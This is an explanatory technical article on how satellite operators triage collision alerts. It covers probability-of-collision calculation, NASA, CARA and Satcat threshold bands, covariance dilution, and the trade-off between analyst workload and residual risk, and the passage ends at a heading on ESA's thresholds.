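# Automated exclusion and human review of collision alerts: how triage thresholds divide workload and residual risk

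## How a collision alert is made and sorted

In satellite operations, a collision alert is a forecast that two orbiting objects will pass close to each other within the next several days. Operators call the predicted close approach a conjunction. The time of closest approach (TCA) is the moment when the two objects should be nearest each other. Nearly all conjunctions end harmlessly, but operators still need a way to decide which ones deserve attention and which few call for an avoidance manoeuvre, a change of orbit that lowers the risk.

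Space surveillance networks regularly track more than 39,000 objects. *Advanced Collision Avoidance NorthStar's Solution for Safe and Efficient Satellite Operations* (Budoni, Thorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that current methods produce millions of warnings a year from the paths of those objects, many of them about approaches that need no action. People cannot study that many, so software closes most of them without human review. How safe this is depends on where the operator sets the thresholds and how much risk remains in the alerts that nobody reviews.

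NASA's best-practice handbook (2026) divides collision avoidance into three steps. Screening finds close approaches, risk assessment estimates how likely and how damaging a collision would be, and mitigation is whatever the operator does in response. In the American system, the military does the screening, and the satellite's operator or a contractor does the rest. A team called Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) does the risk assessment for NASA's roughly 80 uncrewed satellites in Earth orbit.

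### Screening the catalogue

The US military's Space Command keeps a catalogue of orbiting objects from radar and telescope observations. To screen a satellite, its computers move an imaginary ellipsoid along the satellite's predicted path and record every other object whose path enters it. Operators supply the predicted path, including any planned manoeuvres. NASA recommends screening seven days ahead for satellites in low Earth orbit and ten days ahead for higher orbits. The military runs the screening one to three times a day.

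The ellipsoid is deliberately much larger than any distance that would threaten the satellite. This lets the operator see other objects nearby, which helps when checking whether a manoeuvre would steer the satellite towards one of them, but it also makes most alerts harmless. Some exclusion has already happened by this stage, because a pre-filter drops pairs of objects before the detailed comparison and an object that passes outside the ellipsoid produces no alert.

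Each approach inside the screening volume produces a conjunction data message (CDM), a standard file that gives the predicted positions, their uncertainties and the time of closest approach (TCA). Later screenings use newer tracking data and produce further messages about the same event. Even so, the data can be out of date before anyone can act on them. In an example from NASA, an operator submits at noon a path computed from the satellite's position at the previous midnight. The screening takes eight hours and the analysis two more, so the data are 22 hours old by the time they can be used.

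### From miss distance to probability

The message gives the miss distance, which is the predicted separation of the two objects at TCA. A miss distance of 300 metres is comfortable if both positions are accurate to within ten metres, but worrying if they are accurate only to within 200. The message therefore also includes a covariance for each object, a matrix that describes the size and shape of the uncertainty in its position. A third quantity, the hard-body radius, represents the combined size of the two objects. If their centres come closer than that radius, the calculation counts a collision.

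The probability of collision (Pc) combines all three. The usual method dates from work for the Space Shuttle that Foster and Estes published in 1992. NASA's *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) sets it out step by step. The analyst subtracts one position from the other to get the relative position, and adds the two covariances together. The analyst then assigns all the uncertainty to the other object and all the physical size to the protected satellite, which is treated as a sphere with the hard-body radius. The two objects usually pass at more than 10 kilometres per second, so their relative path during the brief encounter is practically a straight line, and the sphere sweeps out a long tube. A collision happens if the other object's true position lies inside the tube.

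Where the object lies along the length of the tube makes no difference, so the calculation can drop that direction and work on a flat plane at right angles to the relative motion. On this plane the tube is a disc and the uncertainty is a two-dimensional bell curve. Pc is the share of the bell curve that falls on the disc:

Pc = (1 / √det(2πC)) ∬_A exp(−½ rᵀ C⁻¹ r) dx dy

Here C is the 2 × 2 covariance of the relative position on the plane, A is the disc, whose centre lies one miss distance from the origin, and r = (x, y) runs over the points of the disc. The exponential term shrinks as a point's distance from the origin grows relative to the uncertainty, and the factor in front makes the density integrate to one over the whole plane.

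When the disc is small and the uncertainty has the same size σ in both directions, the integral is approximately R²/(2σ²) × exp(−d²/2σ²), where R is the hard-body radius and d is the miss distance. With illustrative values of 10 metres for R and 300 metres for d, an uncertainty of 200 metres gives a Pc of about 4e-4, or 4 in 10,000. For the same miss distance, an uncertainty of 100 metres gives about 6e-5, and 50 metres gives less than 1e-9. Very large uncertainties also lower Pc. This effect, known as dilution, can create what Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, call a false sense of safety.

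Pc grows roughly with the square of the hard-body radius, so tripling the radius multiplies Pc by about nine. Operators used to enter a generous 20 metres as a precaution. Hall (2019), in *Determining Appropriate Risk Remediation Thresholds from Empirical Conjunction Data Using Survival Probability*, used archived conjunctions to estimate how such padding affects the number of manoeuvres. The model mission flew for five years in an orbit like that of the Hubble Space Telescope and had to keep its total collision probability at or below 1 in 1,000. It needed about one manoeuvre in ten years with a radius of 5 metres, but 7.7 a year with a radius of 20 metres. NASA advises operators who want extra caution to lower the threshold for action instead, so that everyone can see how much caution they have added.

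The flat-plane method assumes that the two objects' errors are independent, their relative motion is straight, their position errors follow a bell curve, their velocity errors are negligible, and the encounter is a single isolated event. These assumptions mostly hold. NASA analysts compared the method with random simulation on 63,603 isolated conjunctions and found that it understated Pc by a factor of 1.5 or more in 0.258% of them, and by a factor of more than ten in several cases. Budoni and colleagues cite two other surveys in which the method differed strongly from a fuller three-dimensional calculation in 5 to 6% of cases, so the failure rate evidently depends on which conjunctions are included and what counts as a failure. The method typically has trouble with slow encounters between satellites in geostationary orbit.

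Two competent organisations can also calculate different Pc values for the same event. Newman (2025), in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, explains that NASA and the US Department of Defense should expect this because they use different data. In addition, the military's messages often report a quick upper estimate of Pc, which replaces the disc with the square drawn around it. An event near a threshold can therefore be sorted into a different group depending on whose Pc the software reads.

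### One event, message by message

LeoLabs, a company that tracks satellites and debris by radar, has published the history of a real conjunction as successive messages described it.

| Time before TCA | Pc | Miss distance | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 8.9e-3 | 39 m | ± 192 m |
| 3 days | 1.8e-2 | 13 m | ± 111 m |
| 2.5 days | 9.7e-4 | 69 m | ± 80 m |
| 21 hours | 4.6e-5 | 119 m | ± 55 m |
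| 1 hour | 1.8e-7 | 121 m | ± 47 m |

The calculated probability of a collision fell from nearly 1 in 50 three days before closest approach to about 1 in 5 million an hour before it. Over the last 20 hours, the predicted miss distance grew by only two metres, while the uncertainty kept narrowing and the probability fell by a factor of about 250.

Such a steep late drop in risk is ordinary. New tracking data usually reduce the uncertainty, and *Metrics on Predictive Probability of Collision Assessments Reliant on Object State Updates* (Lechtenberg, Gupta and Cerven) describes updates that often lower the risk a great deal and occasionally raise it. In this event, the risk both rose and dropped steeply within four days.

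Most of the industry has settled on a Pc of 1e-4, or 1 in 10,000, as the level above which an operator should act. The decision depends on the Pc at the commitment point, the last moment at which a decision still leaves time to carry out the manoeuvre. An early manoeuvre can be smaller than a late one, but waiting may show that none is needed. Going by the messages in the table, an operator who had to commit two days before TCA would have moved the satellite, while one who could wait until 21 hours before TCA would not have.

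Hall calculated how waiting to commit reduces the number of manoeuvres, using the same model mission with a 10-metre radius. With the same limit on lifetime risk, committing 36 hours before TCA led to about 1.1 manoeuvres a year, compared with 0.7 at 24 hours and 0.3 at 6 hours. A satellite that can respond quickly therefore saves its operators a good deal of work without requiring them to accept more risk.

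Newman (2026), in *Conjunction Assessment Requirements for NASA Spacecraft*, describes two decision points in NASA's process, one for starting to plan a manoeuvre and one for the final go or no-go. Hejduk and Snow, in *CA Risk Assessment Approaches*, recommend a manoeuvre only if Pc exceeds the threshold, tracking has determined both orbits well and space weather is stable enough. The analyst may find, for example, that the prediction of the other object's orbit extends further into the future than the observations can support, in which case a manoeuvre could make things worse.

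If the operator decides to move, NASA recommends reducing Pc to about 3.2e-6 or lower, roughly a thirtieth of the 1e-4 threshold. The operator then has to screen the new path to make sure it creates no other conjunction above that threshold. When the other object is a working satellite, the two operators also have to agree on who moves, because simultaneous maneuvers could cause a collision. This work takes hours of skilled time, so operators try to reserve it for a handful of events.

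### No-review, watchlist and escalate

Organisations use different names for the groups they sort alerts into, but most schemes fit three general labels. Software closes or ignores events in the no-review group without a person looking at them. Watchlist events stay open for new data, but analysts have spent little or no time on them yet. Escalated events go to a person for detailed analysis and a possible decision to act. An automated exclusion is any rule or model that puts an alert in the no-review group or stops it from being raised at all.

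At CARA, according to NASA's *Training Materials and Documentation*, an automated tool processes the screening results and sends trend information to the missions, and analysts then work by hand on the conjunctions they consider high risk. Satcat's *Risk Level Config*, the guide to a commercial service for satellite operators, shows what such a sorting rule looks like in detail. Its recommended settings, which draw on CARA's practice, are these:

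| Satcat's level | Condition | Nearest general label |
|---|---|---|
| High | Pc of at least 1e-4, or a miss of 1 km or less | Escalate |
| Elevated | Pc of at least 1e-7, or a miss of 5 km or less | Watchlist |
| Low | A miss of 10 km or less | No-review |
| No level | None of the above, or no recent message | No-review |

The last column is an interpretation, because Satcat assigns the levels but each operator decides who reads which events. An operator that glances at every Low event has a longer watchlist than the table indicates.

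Because these settings join their conditions with "or", an event with a tiny Pc still reaches the High level if the predicted miss is a kilometre or less. This gives some protection against a misleadingly low Pc, but leaves more events to read. The last row adds a less obvious exclusion, dropping an event to No level, whatever its Pc was, if no new message arrives for 48 hours. Satcat gives a sensible reason: messages stop once a manoeuvre or better tracking has cleared the approach, so an old level tends to overstate the risk. But a broken data feed would also stop the messages, so an operator who relies on this rule needs another way to detect one.

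NASA describes the threshold for action as a function of the operator's tolerance for risk and the number of conjunctions the operator can mitigate, so it reflects staff capacity as well as a judgement about safety. When too many events exceed the threshold, NASA suggests ranking them by how much debris a collision would create, and allowing a threshold ten times more lenient for those that would produce little, perhaps fewer than 50 pieces.

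### Counting the hours and the risk

Workload is the number of events in each group multiplied by the minutes people spend on each event, summed over the groups. An operator can compare that total with the available staff hours. The yearly figure makes staffing look slightly more adequate than it is, because escalations do not arrive evenly spaced. Three in one afternoon, each needing four hours of work before its commitment point, can overload a team that has plenty of hours over the year.

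Residual risk is the risk that remains after all filtering, review and action. It has several sources that behave differently, one of which is the excluded events. The chance that at least one excluded event ends in a collision is 1 − ∏(1 − Pc), where the product runs over all excluded events. For small values, the sum of the Pc values is almost exactly equal to this chance and is never less than it.

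Reviewers' mistakes are a separate source of residual risk. This risk is roughly the miss rate, the share of truly dangerous events that reviewers fail to flag, multiplied by the total collision probability (Pc) of the events on which they should have acted. The miss rate may change with the workload. Reviewers also knowingly accept some risk, since most watchlist events never come near the threshold for action.

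Untracked objects never generate an alert, so no triage threshold affects the risk they pose. *Conjunction Assessment* (Newman and Mashiku, 2022) gives the limit for reliable tracking as about 10 centimetres in low Earth orbit and 50 centimetres in geostationary orbit. Budoni and colleagues report an estimate of more than a million pieces of debris larger than 1 centimetre, compared with about 39,000 objects in the catalogue.

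The following example is invented, and its numbers describe no real satellite. Suppose that one satellite has 4,500 events a year, sorted like this:

| Group | Events | Mean Pc | Minutes each | Hours a year | Sum of Pc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-review | 4,300 | 1e-8 | 0 | 0 | 4.3e-5 |
| Watchlist | 190 | 3e-6 | 10 | 31.7 | 5.7e-4 |
| Escalate | 10 | 2e-4 | 240 | 40 | 2.0e-3 |

Staff spend about 72 hours a year on this satellite. The no-review group contains more than 95% of the events but less than 2% of the total Pc. Spending just one minute on each of those events would take another 72 hours and double the workload, so there is a strong case for leaving them unread.

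If the operator raises the lower threshold to move the 95 least risky watchlist events, with a mean Pc of 1e-6, into the no-review group, this saves 950 minutes, or about 16 of the 72 hours. The excluded risk roughly triples, rising by 9.5e-5 from 4.3e-5 to about 1.4e-4. The 95 added events carry more than twice the combined risk of the 4,300 already in the group. A report that gave only the share of alerts closed automatically would show a rise from 95.6% to 97.7%, but not the increase in excluded risk.

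The value of the change depends on how much risk analysts can remove with the 16 hours it frees. If they wrongly dismiss one average escalated event, they leave a risk of 2e-4 in place, which is more than the total risk in the enlarged no-review group. Preventing one such mistake about every two years would therefore offset the risk added by the change. This overstates what is needed, because it assumes that ten minutes of review would have removed all the risk in the 95 events, when in practice reviewers would have taken no action on most of them.

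Saving 16 hours a year hardly matters for one satellite, but for a hundred identical satellites the saving is about 1,600 hours a year, close to a full-time job. The expected rate of collisions from excluded events across the hundred rises from about one in 230 years to about one in 70. The ratio of time saved to added risk is the same as for one satellite, but both are now large enough to matter.

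This arithmetic assumes that Pc is well calibrated, so that about one in a million events with a Pc of 1e-6 would end in a collision. Nobody can confirm that by counting collisions, because at 4.3e-5 a year, the original no-review group would produce one in about 23,000 years of flying a single satellite. Analysts have to test calibration indirectly. Lechtenberg and colleagues checked whether later messages changed Pc as often as the stated uncertainties implied. Their preliminary result, from 1,000 samples, was that the projected uncertainties were marginally conservative. That is mildly reassuring, but it tests the consistency of the forecasts, not the collision rate. ISO's technical report *Space systems — Avoiding collisions among orbiting objects* (2021) notes that all assessment techniques "suffer false positives and/or missed detections."

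The sum is also correct only if the software keeps scoring new messages for events in the no-review group and can still move those events up. The invented figures count each event at its last Pc, as Hall does when estimating the risk that an event carries if nobody manoeuvres, so an event that climbed from 1e-8 to 2e-4 appears in the escalate row. If the software instead closes events for good at the first low reading, nobody reviews that event, and it alone adds more risk than all 95 events that the operator moved on purpose.

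## NASA: three risk bands and the problem of low probabilities from poor tracking

According to NASA's *Step 2*, a guide to assessing close approaches, a Pc above 1e-7 merits operational attention and a Pc above 1e-4 requires mitigation. These thresholds create three bands, which roughly match the no-review, watchlist and escalate labels. NASA's CARA team keeps scoring events even when the first Pc is low. Hejduk and colleagues report that the team usually finds an event seven days before TCA and then receives updated positions and uncertainties three times a day, so an event has about twenty chances to change bands.

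The upper threshold used to be higher. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) reported in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that CARA monitored every event above 1e-7 but treated only those above 4.4e-4 as high risk.

### What analysts do in each band

Software processes every event first. *NASA Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) Updated Requirements Architecture* (Newman, Mashiku and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that reads incoming messages, checks the quality of the orbits, calculates Pc, and writes and distributes reports. Under NASA's rule, an event whose Pc stays below 1e-7 needs no attention beyond this automated processing. The team monitors events in the middle band as new tracking arrives.

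CARA moves an event from routine handling to a "high-interest" category when it looks dangerous enough, and analysts prepare a briefing for the mission. They plot how Pc changes with the assumed hard-body radius, run random simulations where the flat-plane method is unsuitable, and estimate how much debris a collision would create. They also chart possible manoeuvre times and sizes and mark the ones they recommend. In 2019 they aimed for a Pc of 1e-10 after the manoeuvre, far stricter than today's target of 3.2e-6. According to Newman, NASA requires missions to agree their procedures with CARA before launch.

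CARA began linking staff time to risk when it changed its operating concept in 2014. Newman, Frigm and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution and Implementation of the NASA Robotic Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis*, explain that after ten years of operations CARA wanted to work intensively on high-risk events and stop spending effort on low-risk ones, so it changed how it characterised, reported and refined its risk estimates. They predicted that CARA, the military screening centre and satellite operators would all use resources better, but this was not a measured saving.

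Individual missions can divide the bands more finely. For its Earth Observing System satellites, NASA uses five levels at the point where the mission decides whether to manoeuvre:

| Level | Pc | Course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1e-5 | No avoidance manoeuvre |
| Yellow | 1e-5 to 1e-4 | None, or retime a routine burn that counters drag |
| Orange | 1e-4 to 1e-3 | Manoeuvre, typically where uncertainties are low and the mission's requirements allow it |
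| Red | 1e-3 to 1e-2 | Manoeuvre even if this breaks mission or science requirements |
| Black | 1e-2 or more | Manoeuvre at all costs, even during an unrelated fault on the satellite |

At the yellow level, an event is below the mitigation threshold, but staff can still respond easily by moving a burn that the satellite needs anyway. NASA has counted 487,048 conjunction data messages for these satellites. Its software retrieves the messages and produces reports that the team uses to identify the cases that need action.

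### How many events fall into each band

The best available count comes from a dataset of real NASA conjunctions. In *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025) took the message closest to 12 hours before TCA for each of 76,225 events. They calculated Pc twice, first with a hard-body radius suited to each mission and then with the old precautionary value of 20 metres.

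| Band | Events, mission-specific radius | Share | Share with a 20-metre radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1e-7 | 69,180 | 90.8% | 86.1% |
| 1e-7 to 1e-4 | 6,727 | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| Above 1e-4 | 318 | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Most events in the lowest band are far below its upper edge. Three-quarters of all events have a Pc below 1e-26, and only about 0.8% lie between 1.7e-8 and 1e-7. NASA could therefore reduce the lower threshold from 1e-7 to 1.7e-8 and add fewer than 600 events to the 7,045 that already merit attention. Raising it to 1.6e-6 would remove nearly half of those 7,045.

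Multiplying the mean Pc by the 76,225 events gives a total of about 1.35. A few very high values dominate that total (the largest is 0.35), and the dataset records no collisions. The percentiles that Elkantassi and colleagues give imply that the lowest band contributes at most 0.00025, or less than one part in 5,000 of the total. On these figures, leaving 91% of events unread adds almost no collision risk.

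Many operators, however, must decide earlier than twelve hours before TCA. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, counted events for 28 satellites between October 2018 and December 2023. Two days before TCA, a satellite at 600 to 800 kilometres had about 1.7 events a year with a collision probability above 1e-4, while one at 350 to 500 kilometres, where drag makes orbits harder to predict, had 7.7. These are about 0.3% and 0.6% of the events at each altitude, so deciding earlier does not greatly change the share of events above the threshold.

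Screening volumes exclude some conjunctions before the bands apply. In March 2026 NASA introduced volumes designed to capture 99% of conjunctions with a Pc above 1e-4, so it accepts missing about 1% of the events that would require mitigation. The old volumes predated large satellite constellations and no longer met the capture requirement consistently. The new volume is about five times as large as the old one between 500 and 750 kilometres, but a twenty-fifth as large between 1,200 and 2,000 kilometres. The shares in each band will have shifted as a result.

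### Why a low Pc can mean "safe" or "unknown"

The calculation that the lowest band contains almost no risk takes every Pc at face value. But some low values come from poor tracking. The example from the previous section, with a hard-body radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss of 300 metres, shows how this happens if the uncertainty σ starts large and shrinks while the predicted miss stays the same:

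| Uncertainty σ | Pc |
|---|---|
| 10 km | 5.0e-7 |
| 3 km | 5.5e-6 |
| 1 km | 4.8e-5 |
| 500 m | 1.7e-4 |
| 212 m | 4.1e-4 |
| 100 m | 5.6e-5 |
| 75 m | 3.0e-6 |
| 50 m | 3.0e-10 |

The approximation R²/(2σ²) × exp(−d²/2σ²) explains the rise and fall. When σ is 10 kilometres, the bell curve is so wide that only a minute part of it covers the 10-metre disc. A smaller σ concentrates the probability around the predicted position. While the curve is still wide, the disc 300 metres away is close to its centre, so the disc's share grows with the first factor, R²/(2σ²). As σ approaches the miss distance, the disc begins to lie on the slope of the curve and the exponential factor falls. Pc peaks when σ is the miss distance divided by √2, here 212 metres. Below that, the exponential factor falls faster than the first factor grows, so Pc drops sharply.

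An uncertainty of 1 kilometre thus gives almost the same Pc as one of 100 metres, about 5e-5, and software would put both events on the watchlist. With 100 metres, the tracking data are evidence that the objects will miss. With 1 kilometre, they provide little evidence either way, and Pc is low mainly because the other object could be in so many places. Hejduk and colleagues compare this to two cars in a large car park. Someone who knows that the cars are at opposite ends can be confident that they are not side by side. Someone who knows only that both are somewhere in the car park would also guess that they are not side by side, but has no evidence that they are apart.

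Analysts call the side of the peak where uncertainties are small the robust region and the side where they are large the dilution region. A Pc above the threshold is a reason to act in either region. A Pc below the threshold indicates safety in the robust region but supports no conclusion in the dilution region.

An event typically starts in the dilution region, and its Pc climbs to the peak and then drops as TCA approaches. If the objects are going to collide, Pc does not drop. But a steep climb does not prove a collision is coming. When NASA's TIMED satellite, which could not manoeuvre, passed the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2221, Pc kept rising until closest approach and the two still missed. Real events also follow the curve less closely than the table does, because each update changes the predicted miss distance as well as the uncertainty.

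Dilution affects the decision only if the peak is above the threshold for action. Hejduk and Snow call an event critically diluted if its Pc is below 1e-4 but would exceed 1e-4 at the peak. The example with σ at 1 kilometre meets that definition. If the predicted miss were 1 kilometre instead of 300 metres, the peak would be 3.7e-5, and better tracking could change the decision only if it also moved the predicted positions.

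### Two stricter rules and what they would cost

One proposed remedy is the maximum-Pc method, which Salvatore Alfano published in 2005. It shrinks the covariance step by step, keeping its shape and the predicted miss distance fixed, until Pc stops rising. The operator then compares this maximum with the usual threshold. Hejduk and colleagues show two archived events. One had a Pc of 6.3e-9 and a maximum of 4.6e-6, so the operator could dismiss it either way. The other had a Pc of 6.9e-7 but a maximum of 4.6e-4, enough to justify a manoeuvre. They add that the name is misleading, because tracking updates change both the predicted miss distance and the shape of the covariance, so the true Pc may later exceed the "maximum".

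The ellipse-overlap method replaces Pc with an ellipse that should contain the other object's true position with, say, 95% confidence. The rule is to manoeuvre if the ellipse touches the hard-body disc. Greater uncertainty makes the ellipse larger, so poor tracking can never make an event look safer.

In 2019 Hejduk, Snow and Newman tested both methods on about 11,000 events from 2017 and 2018, involving 12 NASA satellites in near-circular orbits at about 700 kilometres. They counted the events in the dilution region for which each rule would have required action:

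| Time before TCA | Standard Pc above 1e-4 | Maximum Pc above 1e-4 | 95% ellipse overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |

For events in the dilution region, maximum Pc roughly doubled the number of actions, and ellipse overlap multiplied it by six to ten. Using a 90% or 99% ellipse instead made little difference to the overlap count. Only 40 to 45% of the events that needed action were in the dilution region, so maximum Pc would raise the total number of actions to about 1.6 times its previous level.

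Hejduk and colleagues thought that missions could tolerate maximum Pc in 2019, but not after the Space Fence, a new military radar, began to track smaller objects. They cited predictions that the catalogue of about 22,000 objects would grow three- to tenfold. It has grown more slowly, to about 39,000. NASA attributes the increase in CARA's events since 2020 to new satellites and debris-generating events.

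The later count by Hejduk and Snow gives a more favourable view of maximum Pc. These are their yearly rates for one satellite, two days before TCA:

| Altitude | Pc above 1e-4 | Critically diluted | 3σ ellipse overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–800 km | 1.7 | 1.4 | 84 |
| 350–500 km | 7.7 | 3.2 | 242 |

The middle column shows roughly how many actions maximum Pc would add. Hejduk and Snow concluded that operators could probably handle these extra actions, perhaps as exceptions within the existing Pc process, but that most would be unwilling or unable to manoeuvre at every overlap. They also found that most critically diluted events, including more than nine in ten at the lower altitude, involved objects large enough to produce at least 100 pieces of debris in a collision. The standard rule therefore leaves few events unresolved, but a collision in one of them would usually be serious for everyone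 operating in that orbit.

### NASA's case for doing nothing when the data are ambiguous

CARA recommends treating a diluted Pc like any other, so an event below 1e-4 needs no manoeuvre even if the tracking is poor. NASA's *CARA Research and Development* includes the findings that the ordinary Pc is a durable measure and that maximum Pc is not sufficient on its own.

Hejduk and colleagues defend this by treating each decision as a hypothesis test, in which a default assumption stands until evidence overturns it. Their default is that the satellites will miss each other, so the mission stays on course unless the event meets all three of CARA's conditions for a manoeuvre, which concern Pc, orbit quality and space weather.

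Hejduk and Snow give practical reasons for putting the burden of proof there. A manoeuvre carries its own risks, such as a stuck thruster, and interrupts the satellite's scientific work. Poor data also make a manoeuvre harder to plan, because the satellite has to move further when the other object's position is very uncertain. They also ask how anyone could certify that the new path is safer when the information about the old one is suspect.

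Hejduk and Snow also appeal to consistency. A NASA model of low Earth orbit contained 300,000 objects of at least 1 centimetre, of which radar and telescopes tracked only about 25,000. Operators accept the risk from the other 92% whenever they fly. Hejduk and Snow liken an untracked object to a tracked one with infinite uncertainty, and find it odd to demand a large manoeuvre when a little is known about an object but no manoeuvre when nothing is known.

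The practical reasons are more persuasive than the argument from consistency. Operators cannot steer around an undetected object, but if they know about a diluted event, they can ask for more tracking or move the spacecraft. Whether a manoeuvre is worthwhile depends on how much risk it would remove, not on the size of the unavoidable risk. Critics of Pc have a specific objection on this point.

### The false confidence objection

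Balch and colleagues treat Pc as a measure of an analyst's knowledge, not of how often such an encounter would end in a collision. Two objects on their actual orbits will either collide or miss, and chance enters only through errors in the tracking data. Their false confidence theorem states that, for any method that represents this kind of uncertainty with ordinary probabilities, there are always some false propositions to which the method is very likely to assign a high degree of belief. In conjunction analysis, "these two objects will miss" can be one of them. When the uncertainty is large, the calculation assigns nearly complete belief to a miss whatever the tracking data show, even if the objects are about to collide.

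In *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) simulated a direct hit with a hard-body radius of 10 metres and an uncertainty of 100 metres. They drew 10,000 predictions that differed only through random error. In 2% of them, Pc was below 1e-4 and an operator would have dismissed the event. Somebody who took the threshold to mean one wrong dismissal in 10,000 would have underestimated the failure rate for real collisions by a factor of 200.

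This result extends to other uncertainties. For a direct hit with the same σ in every direction, the factor exp(−d²/2σ²) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that Pc falls below a threshold T is then T divided by the largest possible Pc, R²/(2σ²):

Chance of missing a direct hit ≈ 2σ²T/R², up to a maximum of 1

With a radius of 10 metres, NASA's two thresholds give these results:

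| Uncertainty σ | Direct hits below 1e-4 | Direct hits below 1e-7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2% | 0.002% |
| 500 m | 50% | 0.05% |
| 1 km | 100% | 0.2% |
| 5 km | 100% | 5% |

Once the uncertainty exceeds about 700 metres, no predicted Pc can reach 1e-4, and the mitigation rule misses every direct hit. The 1e-7 threshold is far less vulnerable, and at 1 kilometre it still keeps 99.8% of direct hits out of the no-review band. This is a good reason for the watchlist to extend so far below the action level. Balch and colleagues doubted that sensitivity to small probabilities would solve the problem. They have a point about the final decision, because an event on the watchlist leads to a manoeuvre only if better tracking raises its Pc before the commitment point.

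Their remedy is ellipse overlap (in three dimensions, ellipsoid overlap). They prove that manoeuvring whenever the regions overlap caps the collision risk at a level the operator chooses. Hejduk and colleagues reply that this would require an unsustainable number of manoeuvres, and note that Balch has acknowledged the method may not be workable in practice.

The other part of the reply is that direct hits are rare. A rule that misses 2% of them still removes 98% of the collision risk from the objects it covers. Hejduk and Snow recommend a calculation that Sweetser and colleagues proposed in 2020, which multiplies a satellite's lifetime risk from trackable objects by the share of direct hits that the rule would miss. If the lifetime risk is 4e-4 and the rule detects 90% of hits, a risk of 4e-5 remains. This calculation combines the failure rate that concerns the critics with the risk to the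 mission that concerns NASA. The result depends on how often uncertainties are 100 metres and how often they are several kilometres when the decision is made, so a mission that flies among well-tracked objects can rely on Pc much more than one that does not.

### Testing the miss distance instead

Two papers from 2025 examine a less drastic alternative to ellipse overlap. Hejduk, one of the main defenders of Pc, co-wrote both with critics of it. Analysts using the alternative method assume that the true miss distance equals the hard-body radius, so that the objects would just touch. They then calculate the p-value, which is the probability that tracking errors would produce a predicted miss at least as large as the one observed. A very small p-value is evidence against a collision, while a large one means that the data cannot rule it out.

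In the example with a predicted miss of 300 metres, the p-value is about 39% when the uncertainty is 1 kilometre and 0.2% when it is 100 metres, although Pc is almost identical in the two cases. The p-value is not a chance of collision, and values of 10 to 50% are common several days before TCA because the uncertainty is still large. The p-value is also more reliable than Pc when a data provider inflates a covariance as a precaution, because in the dilution region this makes Pc misleadingly lower.

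Elkantassi and colleagues compared the two measures on the NASA dataset, using a Pc of 1e-4 as the reference:

| p-value threshold | Both methods flag | Only the p-value flags | Only Pc flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-4 | 315 | 11,261 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 236 | 5,010 | 79 |

With the stricter setting, the p-value flags about 37 times as many events as Pc does. That is more than all the events above 1e-7, so the new top band would hold more events than NASA's whole watchlist. The looser setting still flags 17 times as many and drops a quarter of the events that Pc would have escalated. Elkantassi and colleagues call the extra events false alarms and the dropped ones missed detections, but caution that these labels mean only disagreement with Pc, since no event in the data ended in a collision.

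Better tracking would greatly reduce the number of extra events at the stricter setting. Dividing every covariance by 100, which makes each position ten times more precise, reduced that number from 11,261 to 1,594.

To test detection, Carpenter and colleagues had to create artificial collisions, so they took 19,317 real encounters and made two versions of each, one shifted into a direct hit and the other into a miss. When the misses were far from the hits, the p-value and Pc both separated them well. When the misses were close, the p-value produced fewer false alarms than Pc at any given rate of undetected hits. But half of the test cases were collisions, whereas almost no encounters in orbit are, so even a small false-alarm rate would create far more work than the test suggests.

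Carpenter and colleagues estimate that a p-value threshold of about 1% would roughly match the error rates that operators seem to intend with a Pc threshold of 1e-4. This p-value threshold lies between the two settings in the table, so it would flag at least 5,246 events on the same dataset, compared with 315 for Pc. They call for a test on a very large set of past conjunctions to find out whether operators can reduce false alarms to a tolerable level.

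### Satcat's additions to the bands

The commercial service Satcat uses NASA's two thresholds but adds safeguards against dilution. It marks events in the dilution region and reports the maximum Pc beside the ordinary one, leaving the operator to decide how to respond if the two differ. It also applies miss-distance triggers of 1 kilometre for High and 5 kilometres for Elevated, regardless of the Pc.

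The 1-kilometre trigger fits the problem fairly well. With a 10-metre radius and the same uncertainty in every direction, an event can reach a Pc of 1e-4 only if its predicted miss is less than about 610 metres, whatever the level of uncertainty, so the trigger would escalate every critically diluted event. The limit is higher when the uncertainty is long and thin, as Elkantassi and colleagues found it usually is. If the uncertainty ellipse is 100 times as long as it is wide and the miss lies along its length, the limit is about 6 kilometres, so the trigger would leave some critically diluted events at a lower level.

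The trigger also depends on the predicted miss, which poor tracking can make too large. For a direct hit with an uncertainty of 1 kilometre in each direction, the predicted miss is 1 kilometre or less only about 39% of the time. This is still better than the Pc threshold, which would never escalate such an event. The 5-kilometre trigger would put nearly all the remaining cases on the watchlist.

Operators can change these settings, which affects which events go unreviewed. By default, Satcat sets the level from the message it ranks as most trustworthy, but an operator can instead use the highest result among the latest messages from all data sources. An operator can also require an event to meet every condition for a level instead of any one of them, which would remove the miss-distance trigger's protection against a diluted Pc. Customers who had set thresholds under Satcat's earlier system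 start with a single High level. Until they add others, every event is either High or No level, and there is no watchlist.

The rule that drops an event to No level after 48 hours without a new message matters most early in the week. If the last message arrives five days before TCA, the event loses its level three days before TCA, when a mission that commits at two days still has time to investigate. If the last message arrives at three days, the event keeps its level until one day before TCA, after the mission has committed. Satcat lets operators leave the cutoff unset, but then events keep their level however old the last message is, and staff have to clear outdated events themselves.

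## ESA and CNES: when an event is passed to an analyst

The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, sort events mainly by Pc, but they allow for doubtful covariances at different stages. ESA's Space Debris Office escalates events on their ordinary Pc, and its analysts then often test other covariances by hand. CNES first recalculates Pc with a range of covariances and sorts events by the highest result, so it can escalate an event that ESA's rule would not.

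### How ESA chooses a threshold

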